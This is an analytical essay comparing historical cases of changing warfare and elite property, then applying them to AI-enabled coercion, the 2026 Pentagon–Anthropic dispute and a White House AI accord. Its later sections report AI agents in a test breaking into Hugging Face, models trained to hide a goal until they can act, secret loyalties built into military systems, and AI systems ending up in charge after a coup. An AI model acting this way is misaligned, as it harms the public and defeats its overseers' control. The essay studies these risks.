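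Armoured forces are less useful against rebels. Choulis and colleagues cite Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, who found in 2009 that more mechanised governments were less likely to defeat insurgencies, and Jonathan Caverley and Todd Sechser, who found in 2017 that mechanisation was associated with longer civil wars. Lyall and Wilson argue that an army living off the land has to deal with villagers every day and so learns who the rebels are. An army that gets its fuel and food from distant bases learns much less, and soldiers inside vehicles talk to few people.

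Such an army may have to buy local help. In Iraq in 2007 and 2008 the United States paid around 100,000 men about $300 a month each to guard their own districts. Most were Sunni Arabs, and many were former insurgents. Tribal leaders recruited many of the men and gained money and influence from the arrangement. The Iraqi government took over the payments from late 2008. It had promised the men jobs, but by mid-2010 it had found work for fewer than half of them.

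## What the cases share and where they differ

By the time of the mass army, few landowners in the great powers still commanded their own fighters, so conscription affected their taxes more than their hold on land. Earlier changes in warfare affected armed elites directly, with very different results. The table compares all eight cases, with separate rows for the Ottoman and Russian cavalry because their fortunes differed so much.

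| Case | What changed | Who lost command of armed force | Who gained it | How long it took | The old elite's property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman civil wars | Soldiers looked to generals for farms; weapons hardly changed | The Senate | Rival generals, then one emperor | 88 BC–AD 6, about 90 years | Expropriated during the wars; taxes later paid for veterans |
| Foot soldiers against knights | Cheap infantry learned to beat cavalry | Mounted knights, in part | Flemish and Swiss communities; in England, the king and the lords who recruited for him | 1302–1350s, about 50 years | Kept |
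| Siege cannon | Guns broke medieval walls | Nobles who relied on castles | Kings, princes and rich cities | 1420s–1620s, about 200 years | Mostly kept, with paid offices added; some castles destroyed |
| War paid from taxes | Armies came to depend on regular revenue | Nobles and assemblies in France and Prussia | Kings there, Parliament in England | 1439–1789, 350 years | Kept, with tax privileges in France and Prussia |
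| Ottoman cavalry | Sieges and salaried infantry | Timar-holders | Janissaries and notables, then the sultan's new army | 1578–1831, about 250 years | Taken back by the treasury; many of the last holders got pensions |
| Russian cavalry | Conscript regiments | Landed horsemen | The tsar, with nobles as officers | 1640s–1762, about 120 years | Converted into hereditary estates with serfs |
| Japan | Warriors left the land; conscripts later replaced them | Lords and samurai | The central government | 1588–1877, about 290 years | Land replaced by stipends, then bought out with bonds |
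| Southern Rhodesia | Machine guns | The Ndebele king and his regiments | A chartered company, then settlers | 1893–1930, 37 years | Expropriated |
| Mass army | Railways and conscription | Few private forces were left to lose | National governments | 1859–1918, about 60 years | Kept, but taxed much more heavily after mobilisation |

The dates are the least reliable part of the table, since a historian could reasonably choose others that would halve some of the intervals. The outcomes for property are more reliable. In both Rome and Southern Rhodesia, the expropriations happened because commanders who were short of cash had promised their troops land. Rulers who could pay their troops from taxes usually left estates alone. The Ottoman and Japanese governments did take away their elites' incomes, but these came from revenue that the state had granted or was already paying out, and both governments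 badly needed money. The winner's needs seem to have mattered as much as the loser's weakness.

### Do new weapons dispossess the old armed class?

If military technology determined the bargaining power of armed elites, groups whose way of fighting had gone out of date should have lost their land soon afterwards. Only the Ndebele clearly did. English knights and French nobles kept their estates, and Ottoman cavalrymen lost their grants only over some 250 years. In Rome, soldiers took land on a huge scale without any important new weapon.

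Russia fits the claim worst. Its landed cavalrymen gained their strongest legal hold over the peasants in 1649, just as conscript regiments were replacing them, and in 1762 the crown freed them from service and let them keep their estates.

The comparison between Russia and the Ottoman Empire is a problem for technological determinism, the view that weapons shape society in much the same way wherever people adopt them. Both states came to rely on infantry with firearms, but the Ottomans cancelled their cavalry's grants, called timars, while Russia made its cavalry's grants hereditary. The Russian horsemen could become officers, while the sultan could turn a vacant timar into cash.

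Most of these weapons may not have been new enough to count against the claim. Parrott and Ágoston (2025), in their introduction to volume III of the *Cambridge History of War*, name the stirrup, the breech-loading rifle and the machine gun as inventions that made older methods obsolete at once. They find no comparable advance in guns between 1450 and 1850, only small improvements such as the flintlock, which let musketeers stand closer together. Of the elites in the table, only the Ndebele faced an enemy with a decisive advantage in weapons of this kind. The claim could still hold for sudden changes, but only this case supports it, and Ethiopia's ruling class avoided the Ndebele's fate by buying rifles in time.

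### Cheap weapons and costly ones

A second claim is that cheap weapons spread power and costly ones concentrate it. Rogers comes close to this when he links common infantry to the influence of commoners and siege guns to the strength of central governments. By his figures, one thirteenth-century knight's outfit cost as much as equipping 24 early fifteenth-century archers with bows, swords, helmets and body armour. But low prices help anyone raising troops, including a king. The Flemish guilds gained more from cheap infantry than English archers did, probably because the guilds already had their own organisation and raised the men themselves.

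The best evidence that costly weapons concentrate power comes from naval warfare. As Parrott and Ágoston describe, fleets before the 1650s were largely merchant ships carrying extra cannon. Navies then began to fight in lines, firing whole broadsides at each other, which merchant ships could not survive. A purpose-built warship carried up to 100 guns and needed dockyards for maintenance, so states that could not afford such ships fell permanently behind. Expensive guns concentrated power less clearly on land. In Germany they strengthened princes and cities, and the country stayed divided.

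The mass army is the worst fit for the claim that people gain political power when they can afford their own weapons. Its railways and artillery were far too expensive for any private person, yet several countries that raised mass armies gave more people the vote. The Soviet Union fought with the same kinds of weapons but gave its soldiers no such rights. Japan also fits the claim poorly, because farmers there owned thousands of cheap guns for more than two centuries without gaining any say in government.

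One problem with the claim about cheap weapons is that a weapon can cost far less than a force that can win. If "cheap" refers to the whole force, the claim explains the case of Japan's farmers, who could afford guns but not a campaign. It still does not explain why voters gained power in some countries with mass armies but not in others.

### Is a useful elite a safe one?

The third claim is that property is safest when its holder is useful to those who now control military force. Russian and French nobles served as officers and kept their land. The Ottoman government let the timars lapse once notables could supply troops in place of the timar holders.

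Japan fits the pattern worst. Samurai from Satsuma, Choshu and their allies won the civil war that secured the new government's hold on power, yet within ten years the samurai as a class had lost most of their income. The lords, few of whom had commanded troops at the front, became some of the country's richest investors. One possible explanation is that conscripts could replace the samurai, but only the lords could give the government the peaceful surrender of their domains, which was valuable.

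That answer may be correct, but the claim easily becomes circular, because almost any elite that kept its property can be described afterward as useful in some way. A fair test would require judging usefulness before the outcome was known, and historians disagree about whether the Russian government still needed its landed cavalry even in 1649.

Being useful also did not protect people who could not refuse to serve. The Shona auxiliaries of 1893 helped the company and still lost land. Later, white farmers who wanted African workers had a reason to take more land, because Africans with good farms of their own could refuse low wages. The claim holds up better when limited to groups that could refuse to serve and were hard to replace.

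### Did armies make states, or states armies?

Historians have argued about the wider version of this question since 1955, when Michael Roberts, a specialist on Sweden, gave a lecture on what he called the "military revolution". In his account, Dutch and Swedish commanders between 1560 and 1660 began to use firearms more effectively by drilling musketeers to fight in lines. Rulers needed permanent forces for this training. As armies grew, rulers also had to create new institutions to find the money, men and food. Black, in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, sums up the argument as a claim that modern war made the modern state both possible and necessary.

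In 1976 Geoffrey Parker accepted Roberts's basic thesis of a military revolution, but thought Roberts had dated its start perhaps fifty years too late and neglected sieges. He later argued that the artillery fortress caused armies to grow, because besieging or defending one took so many men. He also used the military revolution to explain how Europeans came to control about a third of the world's land by 1800.

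Rogers objects to treating the changes from 1300 to 1800 as one revolution, because he defines a revolution as a rapid reversal that takes no longer than a human life. He instead borrows the idea of "punctuated equilibrium", which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed in 1972 to describe species that change little for long periods and then change quickly. Rogers counts four bursts of change, in infantry, siege guns, artillery fortresses, and the drill and army growth that Roberts described. Each upset a balance, and the next was partly an attempt to restore it.

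This fits the table better than a single revolution does, because each burst could favour a different group. For instance, siege guns helped kings against castles, and new ramparts then helped rich cities against kings. The weakness is that historians who can count several revolutions can usually find one in the period they study. *The Military Revolution Debate* (2010), a review of the essay collection that Rogers edited, criticises several contributors for doing this. Others, such as John Childs, hold that warfare always changes gradually. Bäckström (2023) replies in *Military Revolution and the Thirty Years War 1618–1648* that nobody has proved that either.

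Jeremy Black reversed the argument in a 1991 book, treating stronger states as a cause of larger armies rather than a result. Wilson (2022) reports in *Of ‘Master’ and ‘Grand Narratives’ and Their Discontents* that Black thought armies could grow only after 1660, when Europe had stronger and more stable states. In Bäckström's summary, part of that stability was regular cooperation between rulers and nobles. The order of events supports Black in some places. Charles VII was collecting permanent taxes before his most successful sieges, and Japanese lords had large, disciplined infantry armies before guns mattered much. In Brandenburg, however, the influence ran both ways, since the army that the diet paid for also strengthened the elector against the diet.

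David Parrott, another critic, argues in *The Business of War* that rulers between about 1560 and 1660 handed much of war over to private contractors, who recruited and supplied soldiers and built warships and fortresses. Commanders borrowed from their own creditors and recovered the money by force if necessary, sometimes on their employer's own territory. If he is right, a ruler could field a large army without a strong state in the same century that Roberts chose. Parrott thinks fully state-run forces were an exception that lasted from roughly 1760 to 1960.

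Parrott's argument also weakens the claim about costly weapons, since much of Europe's most expensive military force was for a time in private hands. But the contractors expected to get their money back, so rulers still had to find taxes or let the troops live off someone else's land. In *From Military Enterprise to Standing Armies* (2010), Parrott adds that a ruler could not simply impose an army on passive subjects, and that relations with provincial elites deserve more attention. Black seems to hold a similar view, and most of the cases in the table support them.

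### War and the size of states

The political scientist Charles Tilly summarized the link as "war made the state, and the state made war". In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) tested one part of this claim, that war made European states larger. They matched maps of state borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states. They counted a territorial gain as war-related only if the state that gained the land had just fought against the state that lost it.

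An index of how concentrated Europe's territory was adds up the squares of each state's share of the land. If three states held 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a continent, the index would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, which is the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state. In Europe the index rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. Prussia and Russia grew mainly through war, while France gained slightly more land peacefully than through war.

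Cederman and colleagues then compared every pair of states in every five-year period, which gave more than three million observations. Large states took much more land from small ones in wartime than in peace, and states that had already gained land through war tended to gain more. The second pattern held when they compared each pair only with itself at other times. In a similar check on whole countries, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

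An earlier study by Scott Abramson found little support for Tilly, partly because large states were more likely than small ones to disappear. Cederman and colleagues also found this pattern overall, but in wartime small states disappeared more often, and many states vanished for peaceful reasons such as dynastic unions. They accept that war and expansion caused each other and doubt that any statistical method could fully separate the two effects. They show that most war-related gains were written into peace treaties, which makes it less likely that the expansion came first.

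Cederman and colleagues' results provide little evidence about weapons, which they did not measure, or about who owned land inside the borders. They note that even France governed largely through local elites until the Revolution. A kingdom could therefore grow a great deal while its nobles kept their estates, as the table suggests many did. The growth also did not last. On a second set of maps, the index fell after the First World War and stood at 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. That was about its level in the early seventeenth century, although weapons had become far more destructive since then. Cederman and colleagues point to nationalism and international norms against conquest to explain the decline.

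### Missing cases and missing records

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of weapons from those of taxes, religion and foreign threats, which often changed together. *New Perspectives on State Formation*, a review of recent books, stresses the medieval Church's role in forming European states, a cause separate from weapons. Russia and Japan also copied foreign regiments, and European kings copied one another, so the cases provide fewer than eight independent tests.

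The surviving records favour winners and people who kept their property. Augustus recorded what he paid for land, and the company in Rhodesia counted the cattle it left to the Ndebele, but nobody left a reliable count of the evicted Italians or the Ndebele dead. A noble family that held its estate for centuries could also keep its documents. Historians therefore probably know more about elites who bargained successfully than about those who did not. Saying that a class kept its land can also be misleading, because many of its families may have lost theirs.

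Wilson observes that historians have often read early modern history as progress towards the modern state and selected evidence that fit. In one familiar version, kings first turn independent lords into a "service nobility" and later open the officer corps to talent. Several rows of the table resemble that story, and some of the resemblance may come from how historians have told it. Black, in *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, warns that the concept of a military revolution can distract attention from regions outside the supposed core, such as the British Isles and eastern Europe.

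The most serious gap is that all eight cases involve a large change in who fought or who held land. Places where new weapons arrived and little else changed would count against the claim that weapons dispossess elites, and Parrott and Ágoston mention several. Ethiopian armies had some handguns by the end of the sixteenth century but still relied mainly on spears and swords. Chinese commanders tested European guns but often preferred mounted archers against steppe nomads. Korea adopted muskets eagerly, then largely stopped developing them during the long peace that followed its defeat by the Qing in 1637. The pattern was different again in the Americas, where the Apaches, the Comanches and the Mapuche of Chile acquired horses after the Spanish introduced them, and many used them to raid their neighbours and demand tribute.

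## How far the cases apply to AI-enabled coercion

Warfare changed in all eight cases, but people still had to carry the weapons. English kings hired archers and Japan's new government replaced samurai with conscripts, but archers could desert and conscripts could mutiny. Some researchers think AI could free rulers from this problem through AI-enabled coercion, the use of AI systems, including autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, to fight and control people in ways that once required human workers. Some of this is happening now, but the most alarming arguments are forecasts about machines that nobody has built.

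### Why being replaceable might matter

Even dictators currently rely on soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the offices, and workers to produce income, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that states also need people to pay taxes. The argument then depends on a forecast that AI systems will do most of this work better and more cheaply than people can. If that happened, soldiers, officials and taxpayers could no longer gain anything by refusing to cooperate. Rights and property that had depended on their cooperation would last only as long as the people in charge wanted them to.

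Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the people its soldiers and police come from, the forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and surveillance might let a government stop protests before they had any effect.

Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if ten commanders all carry it out, and each would obey with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If copies of one AI model run all ten units, they will probably all decide the same way, and the chance rises to 0.9. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. If the units were divided among three independent models, the chance would be about 0.73. Real commanders watch one another,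 so 0.35 is probably too low, but copies of a single model would be more alike than any group of officers. That similarity could also benefit the public, since a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in all ten units.

The historical cases only partly support the idea that people gain rights by being needed. Prussia conscripted its men for a century without giving them equal votes, and the Soviet Union never let its soldiers choose between parties. People seem to have gained rights mainly where they could refuse to cooperate as a group, through guilds, unions or parliaments. People who keep such organisations might keep their rights for some time after machines take over part of their work.

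*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler history in which armoured horsemen favoured autocracy and guns in the hands of ordinary men favoured democracy, but mass-produced smart weapons may now let states fight without popular support. One commenter objects that longbowmen, pikemen and gunners had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy did not follow. This is a good objection, because Europe had several centuries of common foot soldiers and very few democracies. Another commenter argues that democracy needed a class of trained fighters who were numerous and wealthy enough to organise, such as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens. This explanation fits the Flemish guilds better.

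Forethought is most worried about a sudden seizure of power by a few people, while Kulveit and colleagues expect a slow loss of influence that no single decision causes. Powell's rule suggests that people who saw a sudden loss coming would have reason to resist while soldiers could still refuse orders, but that in a slow decline there might never be a good moment to fight.

### A few hundred dollars or several billion

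Only a few companies and governments can afford to develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, while a small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars. The commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* who stressed trained fighters says the future depends on which of these technologies dominates war. If drones do, states will have to inspire a large class of skilled young people who can build and fly them. If frontier models do, states will need to satisfy only a few hundred industry leaders and their engineers, and can watch and manipulate everyone else.

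The war in Ukraine has so far given more support to the drone. By 2025 both armies were using small drones in enormous numbers, most of them flown by a pilot watching through a camera. Jamming often cut the pilot's signal, so manufacturers began adding software that keeps the drone on its target during the last part of an attack, after the pilot has chosen the target. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, but people steered the machines remotely. In 2026, the fifth year of the full-scale war, the armies still needed pilots, mechanics and large numbers of infantry.

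Better software could reduce the pilots' bargaining power even if drones stayed cheap. Suppose a drone costs $500 and one in ten hits its target. Each hit then costs $5,000 and takes ten flights by a trained pilot. If software raises the success rate to one in two, a hit costs $1,000 and takes two flights, and the pilot needs less skill. The software would make the force cheaper for both a government and its opponents, but each would need the cooperation of fewer people.

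Cheap drones do not make an ordinary citizen an effective fighting force. Japan's farmers owned thousands of guns but could not fight a campaign, and a drone owner also needs batteries, spare parts, a way to find targets and somewhere to hide. Drones may still help a group that is already organised, as cheap infantry weapons helped the Flemish guilds.

Access to frontier models may not stay restricted either. Gun founders had to cast each cannon separately, but a company can copy a trained model for almost nothing. Some companies publish models that anyone can download, and thieves might steal others. But the computers needed to run models cost money, so a person running one copy would still be far weaker than a government running a million.

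### People who build and repair the machines

An army that replaces soldiers with machines still needs people, because drones and data centres depend on miners, chip makers, electricians, truck drivers and repair crews. Saigo's rebels ran short of ammunition in 1877 because they could not replace what they used. An automated army would also run short of supplies and working equipment if these workers stopped work.

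These workers would have the most leverage if they were hard to replace and could act together. A few hundred technicians at a critical plant might be able to demand larger concessions than a million soldiers could. But they would be bargaining for themselves, and a ruler could afford to pay them well while ignoring everyone else. Many of them might also live abroad. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a government that automated its army could end up depending on Taiwanese engineers instead of its own citizens, as Menelik depended on European gun sellers.

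Forethought expects robots to take over physical work as well. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also says that building robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress. Until then, the argument that rulers will need nobody depends as much on forecasts about factories and mines as on forecasts about weapons.

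### Revenue that does not come from wages

Rulers in the earlier cases often gave taxpayers a say because they needed their money. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken this need by moving income from wages to the profits of AI systems. Their example is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its people.

Suppose a government collects 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from taxes on profits. It is considering an unpopular measure that would bring in 20 but cause strikes that halve the revenue from wages. It would lose 30 to gain 20, so it drops the idea. If wages provided only 20 of the 100, the same strikes would cost it 10, and the measure would leave it 10 better off. This assumes that strikes do not reduce profits, which is unlikely while companies still need workers.

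The Ottoman sultan was in a similar position after he conquered Egypt, whose cash helped him pay troops who did not hold timars. Norway became rich from oil without becoming less democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. If the same is true of AI, citizens who already control the budget when wages shrink may keep that control, but people who have no vote by then would find it much harder to win one.

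### Surprise attacks and slow fronts

Drones do not consistently favour either attack or defence. Near the front in Ukraine they spot and strike almost anything that moves, so neither side has been able to advance quickly. Against distant targets they have helped the attacker. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks, launched them close to several air bases and wrecked bombers that cost tens of millions of dollars each.

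In the bargaining example, the range of safe settlements disappears once striking first adds 0.1 to either side's chance of winning. Drones that are good at surprise raids could therefore make an agreement between rivals less stable, even if they make territory hard to conquer.

Forethought describes a more extreme advantage, in which a group with a large lead in hacking might take control of someone else's autonomous forces. Whole units have changed sides before, as in the Roman civil wars, but because they expected something from the new commander. A group that hacked autonomous forces could take control without offering anything. If such hacking became possible, dividing an army among several commanders would protect a country much less than it does now.

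### Officers, presidents and developers

Today's officers command weapons, but the state pays and can dismiss them, so they are not an armed elite in the older sense. They still have some power to refuse orders. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the US military has confirmed using AI tools in its 2026 war with Iran and says that people make the final decisions. Automation would leave fewer officers, but each would direct more force. The remaining officers might become more valuable, as Russian nobles did when they moved from serving in the cavalry to commanding conscripts, or the government might replace them with AI systems too.

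A president or prime minister would gain most from machines that put his orders above the law. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy military robots because a rival is threatening it. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but do not settle which comes first. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be loyal to leaders by default, and thinks governments will face pressure to make them law-abiding. But it worries that a leader who pushes hard enough could make them loyal to him.

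AI developers sell their products to people who command troops, much as gunmakers did, and have none of their own. This makes them weaker than seventeenth-century military contractors, who had regiments. Forethought fears that a developer's leaders could secretly build loyalty to themselves into the systems they supply. Researchers have already made experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but there is no public evidence of a military system with such a loyalty.

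### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how much bargaining power a developer has. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

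The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said he had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to cut it off from the government and its contractors. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge noted that the threat to use the Act treated Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

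Hegseth's remark about other suppliers corresponds to the price of hired men in the bargaining model, since a service is worth less when someone else can provide it. The government's behaviour suggests that Claude was hard to replace quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department kept negotiating after the ban and required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post report that the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. Anthropic's leverage therefore came largely from the time it would take to replace Claude, and was likely to shrink as rival models improved.

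Two courts then reached opposite results. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism without giving it a fair chance to respond. She added that the department could still choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

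The courts were applying different laws. Steptoe, a law firm, explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the law in Lin's case required a hostile motive, while the appeals court thought the law before it did not. The dissenting judge thought it did. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

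The judges also disagreed about how much control a developer keeps. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into military systems, could not see how the department used Claude, and could enforce its restrictions only through a contract. The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms. Both accounts can be accurate, because a developer may have no control over a model it has delivered and still have decided, during training, what that model will refuse to do. The developer also decides how to train the next version.

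The case for the government is partly democratic, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company cannot embed its product in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the government and said that his company objected only to a narrow set of uses. Forethought counts both presidents and AI suppliers among the likeliest plotters of an AI-enabled coup. A supplier's power to refuse is therefore a useful check on a president who attempts one, but it is alarming if the supplier is the plotter.

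People whom AI might one day replace also took sides. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired senior officers. They had no formal power over the outcome, though skilled employees can leave a company whose conduct they dislike.

### An accord about something else

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports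 that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method.

The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concern models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. They do not limit what a government may order a model to do or address secret loyalties inserted by a company's own leaders. The accord therefore barely addresses the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories said it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

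### Can machines hold a hostile country?

The longest argument in the comments on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* is about occupation. One commenter argues that winning a war is now easier than governing afterwards, because a modern economy produces little for rulers whom its people reject. The commenter adds that protesters and guerrillas can force a government to fight an occupation of its own country, and that robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to cooperate. Another replies that a government with enough robots to guard its mines and factories would not need the people's cooperation. The first commenter concedes that a ruler could hold the land by killing or expelling the whole population.

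The history of Southern Rhodesia supports parts of both positions. White settlers held most of the best land for decades without the consent of the people they had taken it from, but they did not expel everyone, because they wanted African workers. In 1896 Rhodes negotiated with the Ndebele because driving them out of the hills cost too much. AI might reduce both the need for labour and the cost of fighting, which had restrained the settlers. However, a modern city has far more hiding places and vulnerable equipment than a fenced mine.

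The same commenter guesses, without giving a source, that governments lose such struggles 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Even a small risk can produce concessions. A ruler who has 100 to lose and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all would do better to concede anything up to 10 than to take that risk. If surveillance cut the risk to 1 per cent, he would concede no more than 1. Surveillance could thus weaken protesters' bargaining power without any use of force, even if rulers still needed some legitimacy.

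Rulers also face rivals who copy new weapons. European states quickly adopted one another's guns and drill, and Ethiopia stayed independent by importing rifles. Several companies now have comparable AI models, which makes it less likely that one group could overpower all the others. Forethought accepts that a single dominant developer would raise the risk of a coup but thinks the risk would remain serious with several. It also warns that once AI can do AI research, the leading developer might pull far ahead.

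Copying rivals' military technology protects states from one another better than it protects people from their own government. Prussia and Russia kept up with their rivals partly by taxing their peasants harder, while Poland, whose nobles refused such taxes, lost its independence. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar pressure now, since a country that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall behind one that replaced them with AI.

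### Machines that do not obey

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI systems must be able to rely on them, and recent events cast doubt on their reliability. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lin's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists as undisputed that language models can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little human supervision.

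A plotter would have good reason to hesitate before arming such systems. However, the agents were software in a test, and engineers may be able to make military systems more predictable.

Citizens cannot count on disobedience by AI systems to protect them. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd usually thinks it wrong or has family there. An AI system that ignores its orders need not have such a reason, and it might harm the public as easily as it thwarts a dictator. Forethought adds that a plotter might not know that his AI systems had goals of their own. His coup could succeed for a while and then leave those systems in charge.

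### Shares and other claims on paper

If work brings in less income, more people will have to live on investments or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay prosperous this way even as their wages shrank. But a share is a promise that a company and the courts will treat its holder as an owner, and shareholders with no force of their own rely on others to enforce that promise, as the samurai did with their bonds.

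If AI does make most people unnecessary to those who command force, shareholders would have little to bargain with. A government funded by AI profits has less need to borrow, so investors could not threaten to withhold the next loan, as royal lenders could; that threat was the lenders' main source of leverage. The government might keep paying dividends out of respect for the law, or because seizing companies would frighten the managers it still needed. In the limited access order described by North and his colleagues, privileges last because their holders could otherwise cause trouble, which small shareholders could hardly do.

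If the sceptics are right and rulers still need workers, legitimacy and willing suppliers, the courts should remain useful and confiscation should stay rare. Investors would then have more to fear from elections, because voters who had lost their wages but kept their votes would probably demand higher taxes on the companies that had replaced them. The tax increases of the world wars show how quickly democracies can change the terms of ownership, but a taxed shareholder keeps his vote and part of his income.

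Share prices might not fall as the risk of seizure grows, because higher dividends can offset it. Suppose a share pays 5 a year and investors want a return of 4 per cent, so it sells for 5 ÷ 0.04 = 125. If they come to expect a 2 per cent chance each year that someone will seize it without compensation, the price falls to 5 ÷ 0.06, or about 83. If AI then triples the dividend to 15 but raises the yearly chance of seizure to 6 per cent, the price is 15 ÷ 0.10 = 150. This is higher than at the start, although the chance of losing the share within twenty years is about 71 per cent.

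Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a small current example. The company said the government's designation could cost it billions of dollars (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's action, describing the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Nobody seized investors' shares, and the company was able to sue the government and win in one court. But its investors still faced a large loss because of a dispute over who could limit the use of force, and they had to rely on judges to contain that loss.
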